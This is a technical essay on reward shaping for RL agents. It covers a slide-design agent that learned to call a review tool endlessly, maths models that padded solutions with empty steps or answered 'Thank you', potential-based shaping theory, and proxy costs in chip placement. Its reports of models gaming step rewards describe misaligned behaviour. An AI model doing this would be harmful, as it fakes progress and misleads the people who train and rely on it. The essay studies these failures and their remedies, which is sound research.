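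After 200 training steps, the model's decks averaged 0.724 on 48 briefs, compared with 0.544 before training and 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed 46 of the 48. By step 300, it made two productive calls and then called the review tool on the other 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, so its quality score was zero. The tool returns success even when the deck is empty, so each call earned 0.01 and the episode earned a total of 0.35. Over the same run, the average training reward rose from −0.953 in the first 50 steps to about −0.1.

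The bonus alone can't explain the review loop, because an agent that maximised this reward would make slides instead. At step 200 the model used about 22 turns per deck. A deck of quality 0.724 made in 22 successful turns would earn about 0.72 for quality, 0.21 for successful actions and 0.1 for finishing. The total, 1.03, is about three times what the review loop earned.

The reward used in training also appears to have been different. The model received −2 for output that the program couldn't read as a tool call, −1 for a call that failed, and supposedly a positive score for one that succeeded. But Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam report that successful review calls scored 0.000 in training, so the 0.01 bonus was evidently missing. The highest average in the training log is also 0.000. Every minimum and maximum in the log is a multiple of 1/16, as you would expect from averages of sixteen whole-number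 penalties. Quality scores would have added other fractions. The model therefore probably earned little or nothing in training for making good slides.

Under a reward like that, the review tool is the safest choice because calling it always scores zero. Even if a new slide earned 0.1 when the call worked and lost a point when it failed, the call would have to work more than 10 times out of 11 to score better on average. On this reading, the average reward rose because the model made fewer failed calls, until it made only calls that could not fail.

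Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam give three causes for the collapse:

- They trained without a KL penalty, which is a charge for drifting away from the original model.
- The 0.01 bonus made risk-free tools a local optimum.
- They compared only two attempts at a time. With two unequal rewards, the GRPO formula always gives advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny difference pushes the model as hard as a large one.

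The pair did not repeat the long run with any of these causes changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The training log supports a modified version of the second cause, in which the review tool was attractive because using it carried no penalty, while attempting a slide could lose a point. The log was also hard to interpret during training. Rewards still varied a lot at step 300, which the pair took as a sign of healthy variety until they ran the saved model and looked at its output.

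### Charging for actions that change nothing

For tools that only report on the deck, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest an explicit penalty or a reward that shrinks with each use, but they have tested neither. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses several such penalties for agents that work through shell commands. It deducts reward when an agent runs the same command for the third time in a row, runs a command that does nothing (such as a pause), prints fixed text, or takes any turn except the last without running a command. These rules can only subtract reward, "to avoid the reward itself becoming the source of hacking". According to the paper, they largely prevent agents from inflating the number of steps.

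The rule against repeats would have caught the slide model's 35 reviews, but on its own it would miss an agent that alternates between two harmless tools. A penalty for every turn that leaves the design unchanged is harder to get around, but it also penalises useful turns. A stress analysis, for example, doesn't change the bracket but may be the most valuable call in the episode. The penalty should therefore be small compared with what a useful analysis lets the agent gain later.

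Another option is to phase out the step reward during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on a reward for the final result plus a judge's score for each turn, which encouraged habits such as visual inspection and reflection. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the reward for results fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before it committed to a final result. Reducing the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the fall in results, but the agent averaged only slightly higher on three types of task than one trained on results alone (0.568 compared with 0.559).

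### Padding a solution with empty steps

The best measurements of this fault come from language models that solve mathematics problems. A program can compare each final answer with the correct one, so researchers can easily see when the step rewards diverge from the true objective. The step rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second network trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

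Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested adding the sum of such step scores to the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a standard collection. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it fell further in later passes.

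For example, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then kept adding steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave the short steps shown only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but these scores were still positive, and the model wrote enough steps to reach a return of 146.42, of which the five sensible steps contributed about 4.8.

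Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. Clip caps every step reward at zero:

rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0),

where pₖ is the process reward model's score for step k and η is a threshold. If η is 0.5, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing, and an empty step that scores 0.15 costs 0.35, so padding gets more expensive the longer it goes on. The amplifier rewards of Cao and colleagues have the same cap at zero. Clip doesn't discourage the model from repeating a correct step, which scores well and therefore costs nothing, but the model no longer gains by it.

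Delta pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁.

The last step gets no step reward, because the check of the final answer covers it, and the second-to-last step gets its full score. The intermediate scores cancel, so the rewards for a whole solution add up to the first step's score, which is at most 1. This is the reverse of rewarding a design agent for changes, where the program subtracts the old score from the new one. Here, the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, so nothing the model writes later can increase that step's credit.

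| Reward in training | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but even together they gained less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

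Simpler remedies can fail. A fixed penalty of 0.1 per step still leaves a net reward of 0.85 for repeating a step that scores 0.95. Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't reliably help either, because the model can raise its average by repeating its best step. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated sentences, the padded version could score higher than the original under both methods.

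In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found repetition in a model trained to compare two answers, critique them and pick the better one. Part of the reward measured how closely the model's critiques matched those written by people. The team first tried recall, the share of the human points that the model also made. The model then wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse while its training reward rose.

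They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human point. If people made four points and the model makes all four among twenty critiques, its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.2 and its F1 score is 0.33. After long training, however, the model began repeating the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose, but it chose the better answer less often.

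Wang and colleagues don't explain how repetition raised the score, but this would happen if the scorer counted every copy as a new match. Suppose two of the model's four critiques match two of the four human points, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. If the model adds sixteen copies of one matching critique, 18 of its 20 critiques match. Precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64. In the paper, the model receives a reward only when F1 is above 0.5, so the copies would make it eligible. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

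### Answers with one step or none

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores is the main cause of the trouble. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. It had learned to write high-scoring steps that discuss how to approach a problem without solving it.

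Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. The credit for step t of an n-step solution is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Under summing, the first step gets credit for all four scores, or 1.8. Under PURE, the first three steps each get −0.6 and the fourth gets 0. Another hundred steps at 0.9 would not change the −0.6, so padding is useless. In practice, the program multiplies each reward by a weight,

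exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then sums as usual. With T = 0.1, as in the experiments, the −0.6 in this example receives nearly all the weight.

PURE reached 49.3% on the five benchmarks without using any correct answers in training. Training only on correct answers reached 48.3% and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. But the 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model. At step 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores "Thank you" without information about whether anything follows, and the phrase contains no mathematical error. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone, and they consider it inevitable with current models of this type.

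Another version of the method subtracted, at every step, the average step reward of the other answers to the same problem. Answers with more steps therefore had more subtracted, so the model learned to write everything as one very long step. The team fixed this by calculating the subtraction per token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, with the maximum answer length as a common divisor.

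To stop the empty answers, Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the training problems, about 800 of 8,000. This gave their best result, 53.3%. But when they doubled the weight of the step rewards on a related model, training still collapsed at step 365, a few updates after long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. They tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

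Judging a path by its minimum step reward suits mathematical solutions, where one false step can ruin the answer, but it would suit design search less well. If the step rewards are changes in score, path B from the ten-step example has a minimum of −0.1, because the agent first takes the design apart. An agent that leaves the design alone, the equivalent of "Thank you" in this setting, has a minimum of zero and would rank above path B, even though path B ends at 0.95.

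### Credit up to the first mistake

A long solution that fails near the end contains a lot of good work, and it seems reasonable to give credit for it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, use a second language model, the teacher, to find the first mistake in each failed solution. The method then changes the GRPO advantages, which would normally be the same for every token in a solution:

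- A token in a correct solution gets A₊ − b.
- A token before the first mistake in a failed solution gets λA₊ − b.
- A token from the mistake onwards gets A₋ − b.

A₊ and A₋ are the ordinary advantages of correct and failed solutions, and λ sets how much credit the good beginning gets. The offset b makes the advantages average zero over all tokens in the group.

Suppose half the solutions in a group are correct, all have the same length, and every failed one goes wrong halfway. A₊ is then 1 and A₋ is −1. If λ is 1, tokens before the mistake get 0.5, the same as tokens in a correct solution. The model can increase its total by adding true but useless sentences before the difficult part. If λ is 0, tokens before the mistake get −0.25 and tokens after it get −1.25. The correct beginning is penalised much less than the rest, but the model gains nothing by extending it.

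Han and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with their strongest teacher. The accuracies are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Giving full credit for the beginning of a solution, rather than none, made solutions 30% longer. It also made them less accurate, though they were still more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. When the teacher judged only whether whole solutions were correct, accuracy was 62.4%, so most of the gain comes from having the teacher locate the mistake.

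A long-winded solution may reach the length limit without containing a mistake, so the teacher could approve almost all of it. Cliff therefore also treats any solution that hits the limit as wrong from its first token.

A design agent would need a judge that can identify the first bad change, which is harder than finding an error in a proof. A judge that considered only stress would mark the window in the bracket's plate as the mistake. If an episode ended after the agent had added only three of the four flanges, the result would also count against the window, even though the window makes the best bracket possible.

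## What potential-based shaping guarantees and where the guarantee lapses

An agent can't gain reward from a loop if undoing a change loses exactly as much reward as making it gained. Potential-based shaping gives step rewards this property, and a theorem from 1999 guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Researchers often cite the theorem as a reason to trust a shaped reward, as the developers of the slide-design agent did, but many design environments don't meet its conditions.

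### The theorem and its proof

A potential Φ is a function that gives every state a number, such as a rough quality score for each design. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward, which is whatever the task paid before shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the shaped rewards have the same optimal policies as the base rewards alone. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly mistaken one.

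Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for an episode of n steps by adding up the shaping terms. With discounting, they are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first pair of parentheses cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens to every later potential except the last. What remains is

shaped return = base return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

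The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If Φ(sₙ) is zero, shaping therefore shifts the return of every episode from the same starting design by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of those episodes unchanged. The same holds for averages over episodes, so the ranking of all policies is also unchanged. In a task that never ends, the final term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, without discounting, the task must eventually end whatever the agent does. A fixed limit on the number of design changes ensures this.

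Conversely, if a shaping term depends on anything other than a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some base reward for which it makes a wrong policy optimal. Ng and colleagues add the qualification "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Other terms can be safe in a particular environment. For example, if the best first change to the bracket is to add a rib, an extra point for starting with the rib does no harm.

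Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the full condition for a fixed environment with γ below 1. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a function Ψ such that

expected value of [R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were already optimal and for no others. Here Ψ is the best return that the agent can expect from each state under the new reward. An engineer who wanted to check this condition would need to know the optimal actions, and would then hardly need the agent. The potential form is useful because it works without that knowledge.

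### Why the formula includes the discount factor

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent raises a design's score from 0.3 to 0.8, then undoes the change. If the reward is the plain difference in score, the agent gains 0.5 and then loses 0.5. Because the loss comes one step later, it counts for 10% less, and the loop earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05.

With the potential form, the first step earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42 and the second earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.53. The discounted total is 0.42 − 0.9 × 0.53 = −0.057. An agent that leaves the design at 0.3 for two steps earns −0.03 each time, which also totals −0.057 after discounting, so the loop has no advantage over doing nothing.

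The gain of 0.05 per loop matters only in environments where every further change to the 0.8 design spoils it, since an agent that stops at 0.8 keeps the whole 0.5. In those environments, repeating the loop forever is worth about 0.26, more than the 0.2 for a lasting improvement from 0.3 to 0.5.

The discount factor in the potential form also corrects the ranking of the ten-step paths. With γ at 0.8, plain differences favoured path A, although path B ends with the better design. The potential form gives −0.24 for path A and −0.20 for path B. Path B ranks higher for any γ above zero, because both episodes have ten steps and their totals differ only in the final-score term.

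The reward for beating the best design so far can use the same correction. This reward equals the change in the best score, so the best score can serve as the potential if the state includes it. A step reward of γbₜ − bₜ₋₁, where bₜ is the best score after step t, then ranks episodes of equal length by their best design, regardless of when the agent finds it.

### How the episode ends

The proof needs Φ(sₙ), the potential of the final state, to be zero, and Grześ gives an example of what can happen otherwise. An agent can finish in one of two states. One has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the reward of 100. With shaping, if its current state has a potential of zero, the rewards become 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the state with a base reward of 0 whenever γ is above about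 0.1.

Setting the final potential to zero solves this problem. The last shaping term is then −Φ(sₙ₋₁), which cancels the earlier shaping rewards except for the fixed −Φ(s₀). Leaving the shaping term out of the last step doesn't solve it, because the states one step earlier could have the same misleading potentials.

The potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. If a design environment allows thirty changes, the episode ends with whatever design exists after the thirtieth. The same bracket might therefore have a potential of 0.7 in the middle of one episode and zero at the end of another, which Grześ explicitly allows. The agent should be able to see how many steps are left, or it can't predict when the potential will be set to zero.

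Ordinary code that computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step, including the last, leaves the discounted final potential in the return. If the agent can decide when to stop, this term also rewards stopping early. With γ at 0.9, a design that scores 0.6 after three steps contributes 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.44 to the return, while one that scores 0.95 after ten steps contributes 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33.

### Bonuses for valid or successful actions

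A small bonus for each action that works, like the slide designer's, is not a difference of potentials, because an agent can return to the state it started from and still collect the bonus.

Even a bonus for every action, valid or not, can break the guarantee. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that a constant reward c at every step is equivalent to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For a bonus of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, this potential is −1. To keep the guarantee, the last step would have to give a reward of 1, because the potential rises from −1 to zero. If the environment gives only 0.01 on that step, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode.

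One repair is to record the bonuses and deduct them at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, each deduction must equal the original bonus multiplied by 1/γ for every step in between. Over a thirty-step design episode with γ at 0.99, this factor is at most 1.34, so the repair is practical. Over 1,000 steps, it would reach about 23,000.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried such deductions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with long episodes and very few rewards. The deductions grew so large that the agent stopped learning and never scored a point.

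### Shaping a reward or replacing it

The theorem compares shaped rewards with a base reward, but many design environments have no separate base reward. The airfoil agent's reward was mainly the reduction in drag. AutoTruss's reward, apart from penalties, was the change in κ/M², and some chip-placement agents are rewarded for the change in wirelength, the total length of the connections.

If the base reward is zero at every step, all policies are equally good under it, and the theorem guarantees only that they remain equally good after shaping. If the final potential is also zero, every episode from the same start earns −Φ(s₀), whether the finished design is excellent or useless, so the agent cannot learn to produce better designs.

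These environments work because they leave the final potential in place. The return is then γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so in episodes of equal length the agent maximises the score of the final design. This is a sound way to reward steps, but it makes the score the objective, and the theorem does not protect against errors in the score.

Suppose the engineer has a quick score based on a steady load and a slower one that includes metal fatigue. The starting bracket has a steady-load score of 0.3. A thin bracket would reach 0.9 on the steady-load score and 0.4 on the fatigue score, while a ribbed one would reach 0.5 and 0.7. The engineer wants the ribbed bracket. Without discounting, the two brackets earn these returns:

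| What the agent receives | Thin bracket | Ribbed bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the steady-load score | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, with the final potential at zero | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Fatigue score at the end + changes in the steady-load score | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the final potential at zero | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the third row, the engineer rewards fatigue performance at the end, but the agent still prefers the thin bracket because its return is the sum of the steady-load and fatigue scores. Only the last row is shaping in the theorem's sense. There, the steady-load score guides the agent but drops out of the final comparison, so the fatigue score decides which bracket is better. The Delta remedy for mathematics models worked similarly, with a check of the final answer in place of the fatigue score.

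This may be the theorem's most useful application in design search. The engineer runs the slow simulation once per episode instead of thirty times. Mistakes in the quick score can delay the agent but can't change which design ranks best, although mistakes in the slow simulation still can.

### What a partly trained agent does

The guarantee is about which policies are best, and an agent with limited training may be far from any of them. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often miss the best policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Potential-based shaping does preserve this ranking, but it can still change where in the ranking the agent gets stuck.

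Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that follows. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess that experience gradually corrects. Shaping can save or waste simulations, depending on how good that guess is.

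Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. They used the true value of each cell as its potential, so the best action in each cell earned a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action earned less. The agent learned the route quickly when all Q-values started at 0 or 0.01, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

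If the agent's value estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. If the estimates start at −1, a poor action can look good because a small loss is better than −1, and the agent may stay with the first action it tries.

Müller and Kudenko correct this mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In a second grid experiment with a reward only at the goal, they tried three initial Q-values with different constants. Only the matching constant led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

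The correction was less reliable when the base reward was −1 per step. With γ at 0.95 and initial Q-values of zero, the constant is −20. This adds 1 to each ordinary step, cancelling the −1, but also adds 20 to any step into a final state. Some runs got stuck returning to a non-goal cell where a time limit had once ended an episode. Design episodes are often short, and Müller and Kudenko warn that the method is less suitable for short episodes because they are more likely to end at a time limit.

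The scale of the potential also matters. If the goal is worth 1 and Q-values start at zero, a step from state s into the goal earns 1 − Φ(s), so a potential above 1 would make that reward negative. Müller and Kudenko show that the potential should stay between 0 and 1 in this case.

There is a further difficulty with small improvements, which make up much of the later part of a design search. If the score is the potential, an improvement of size δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

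δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

With γ at 0.99, raising a design's score from 0.800 to 0.805 earns 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.8 = −0.003. Leaving the design alone earns −0.008, so the improvement is still the better choice. But an agent whose Q-values start at zero gets a negative reward for the improvement and will probably try other actions before repeating it. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially with the score. If the potential is 32 raised to the score, any improvement above about 0.003 earns a positive reward, however good the design already is.

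These problems disappear when γ is 1, as it is in most language model training, but the benefit may disappear too. In ordinary GRPO, all attempts in a group start from the same design, so correct shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every return. Subtracting the group's mean to compute the advantages cancels this term, leaving every advantage the same as it would be without shaping. A potential can speed up a language model's learning only if the training method assigns credit to each step separately.

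Outside small test problems, the gain in training speed can be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal difference in how fast training converged. But results were much less sensitive to the weights on the potential-based terms, which made those terms easier to tune. This is expected from the theorem, because multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential and leaves the best policy unchanged.

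### Potentials that change during training

A design agent's potential may come from a surrogate model that the engineer retrains as new simulations arrive. The guarantee can survive this. According to Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, earlier work had established it for shaping terms of the form

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where the subscript gives the time at which the program evaluated the potential. The program has to subtract the same number when the agent leaves a design that it added when the agent arrived.

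Suppose there is no discounting and the surrogate scores design X at 0.5 and design Y at 0.6. The agent earns 0.1 by moving from X to Y. The engineer then retrains the surrogate, which now scores Y at 0.4 and still scores X at 0.5. If the program uses the stored score of 0.6 for Y, moving back to X earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the round trip earns nothing in total. If it rescores Y first, moving back earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the round trip earns 0.2.

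Algorithms that store old steps and learn from them repeatedly need extra care, because the stored rewards may come from different versions of the potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training. Bahrpeyma describes fixed potentials as the case that established theory covers, and considers it unresolved how the speed at which shaping adapts relates to the learner's stability.

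### Potentials that depend on the action

Engineers often have opinions about changes as well as designs, for example that adding ribs near the arm usually helps. A potential Φ(s, a) can express this, but the term left after cancelling is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. To compensate, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before comparing actions.

Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in a published method that learns such a potential from an adviser's rewards. Its developers had argued that starting the potential at zero made compensation unnecessary. But the distortion at each step depends on the potential's current value, which moves away from zero as the method learns.

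One test used a grid of four cells and an adviser that rewarded every move away from the goal. The published method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. With the right compensation, the agent found it. When the advice was good, however, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice influence only the choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. On the small grid, this method found the shortest route despite the bad advice. In two larger tasks, an agent using the method with good advice learned faster than one without advice.

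Fading out the extra guidance worked less well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely score without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Forbes and colleagues reduced this bonus to zero by the middle of training, and the agent's score fell as the bonus faded and didn't recover. Another method, which deducts each bonus one step later, did significantly worse than giving the bonus unchanged and accepting the risk of reward hacking.

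ADOPS adjusts the bonus only where it would otherwise change the agent's decision. It keeps separate estimates of the future base reward and the future bonus. Suppose an action is worth 0.1 less than the current policy in base reward and makes no difference to later bonuses. If the action comes with a bonus of 0.3, ADOPS reduces the bonus to just under 0.1, so the action remains slightly worse. It would leave a bonus of 0.05 unchanged.

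This method allows shaping rewards that no potential could produce, which the qualification to the theorem's converse permits. The best variant, which phases in the corrections during training, scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs of each). The result comes from a single game, and the proof assumes accurate estimates of future rewards, which an agent doesn't have early in training.

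### Potentials from vision-language models

Writing a good potential takes expertise, so Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model instead. A simulated robot arm must perform a task such as opening a drawer or a microwave. The model receives two pictures of the scene and a short description of the goal, and picks the picture that shows more progress. A small network learns a potential from many such choices. Its output stays below 0.9 because reaching the goal is worth 1 per step.

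The models had 8 or 16 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. On sets of 100 test pictures, their accuracy ranged from 47.7% for a drawer to 75.3% for a microwave, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. In four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time.

Using the network's score as a potential still made learning faster than the base reward alone on all five tasks in the main comparison. Adding the score directly to the reward worked about as well on two of these tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the potential-based version improved slightly on the base reward.

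Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. On a door-opening task with 20 runs per setting, the agent learned to open the door even when every label was wrong, although it was slow at first. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time made learning faster.

The agent could tolerate completely wrong labels because the simulator gave a correct base reward based on whether the door was open. If a design agent's only reward were instead the change in a vision-language model's rating of its drawings, the formula for each step could be the same, but the agent would be optimising the rating, including the model's errors.

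## Chip placement: wirelength rewards and the finished chip

Chip placement is a well-documented case in which an agent's step rewards are sound but the score they are based on is questionable. Researchers have trained agents to shorten a chip's wires since 2020, and several teams have run the resulting layouts through the rest of the design process to see how good the finished chips would be. A Google method for this task is at the centre of a long dispute, partly over how well its proxy predicts the results engineers want.

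### What a placement agent does

A block of a modern chip can contain millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates, and up to several hundred macros, which are much larger components such as memories. A netlist records which of these components must be wired together. Macro placement means choosing a position for every macro. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires.

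Engineers want a chip that is fast and small and uses little power. They judge its timing by slack, which is how long before its deadline a signal arrives. A signal that arrives 0.1 nanoseconds late has a slack of −0.1 ns. The worst negative slack is the slack of the signal that misses its deadline by the most, and the total negative slack is the sum for all late signals. If two signals are late, one by 0.1 ns and the other by 0.3 ns, the worst negative slack is −0.3 ns and the total is −0.4 ns.

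A chip layout's quality can't be measured precisely until the wires are in place. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) introduced Google's method and reported that commercial tools take many hours, sometimes over a day, to evaluate one layout. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations would take one machine 114 years. The team therefore looked for a reward that takes a few milliseconds to compute and correlates positively with the true reward.

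The usual measure of wirelength is half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL. For each net, a set of pins that must be wired together, a program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains the pins. Suppose a net connects pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6). The rectangle is 3 units wide and 5 tall, so the HPWL is 8. Moving the last pin to (3, 6) doesn't change the HPWL, because the rectangle stays the same. The HPWL of a layout is the sum over all its nets. The real wires are usually longer than the HPWL, since they have to go round obstacles and each other.

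### One reward at the end or one for every macro

Google's agent places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest, and receives nothing until the last one is down. A simpler program then positions the standard cells in clusters, and the agent's reward is the negative of a proxy cost. In the 2020 paper, this cost combined wirelength with congestion, an estimate of how crowded the wires will be. The open-source version, Circuit Training, which Google later renamed AlphaChip, adds a term for density, or how tightly the components are packed. With the weights that outside researchers have used to test it, the formula is

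cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Lai, Mu and Luo (2022), in *MaskPlace*, give their agent a reward after every macro instead:

rₜ = HPWLₜ₋₁ − HPWLₜ,

where HPWLₜ counts only the pins of the macros placed so far. Suppose the three pins in the example belong to three different macros. The first macro needs no wire and earns 0. The second stretches the rectangle to 3 by 1, which adds 4 units of wire and earns −4. The third stretches it to 3 by 5 and also earns −4. The total is −8, the negative of the final wirelength. If the third macro had gone down before the second, the rewards would have been 0, −6 and −2, with the same total.

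When the step rewards are added up, the intermediate wirelengths cancel, as they do for any undiscounted reward based on changes in a quantity. The agent also places each macro only once, so it cannot collect rewards by moving one back and forth. An agent that maximises this sum therefore minimises the final wirelength of the macros, and any remaining fault comes from choosing wirelength as the goal.

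Discounting would weaken this argument, and the return in *MaskPlace* includes a discount factor, γ. If γ were 0.99, an agent maximising the return would add 20 units of wire a hundred macros later rather than 10 units now.

### When a rougher reward gives a better layout

A dense proxy can lead to better designs than a more accurate reward. Lai and colleagues compared MaskPlace, which trained on HPWL, with DeepPR, an earlier agent that trained on routed wirelength itself. On seven circuits, MaskPlace's layouts needed roughly 60% to 90% less routed wire, by a standard estimate.

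Much of this gap has other causes. DeepPR treats all macros as the same size and places them on a 32-by-32 grid, while MaskPlace uses their real sizes and a 224-by-224 grid. When Lai and colleagues made MaskPlace ignore macro sizes too, its advantage ranged from 7% to 73% across six circuits, though the two agents' networks still differed. The paper also describes DeepPR's reward inconsistently. The text associates routed wirelength with a sparse reward, but a table lists DeepPR's reward as dense.

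A more direct test gave MaskPlace itself a single wirelength reward after the last macro. On the one circuit tested, the best variant had a reward for every macro and a short period of practice on a third of the macros. This supports the use of step rewards for learning to shorten wires. However, the paper reports no timing or power results, so it doesn't show whether the shorter wires would make a better chip.

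### Low proxy cost and poor timing

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran layouts from several methods through a commercial design tool, including the final routing. The current revision describes the dispute as of November 2025. One test circuit is BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros. The table shows its results for NanGate45, an open 45-nanometre technology, in order of proxy cost. Lower is better in the first three columns, and a total negative slack closer to zero is better.

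| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,012.8 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,486.5 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868.0 |
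| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −321.9 |

Simulated annealing is a search method that tries random changes and accepts some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Here it minimised the proxy cost directly. Its layout had the lowest proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human expert's had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had the worse total negative slack.

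The terms of the proxy cost help explain this. The wirelength term is 0.054 for both the annealed layout and the human one, so the whole difference of 0.385 comes from density and congestion. But the commercial tool routed the human layout without breaking any design rules, despite the extra congestion that the proxy predicted. An agent trained on this cost has a strong incentive to reduce crowding that the router could have handled.

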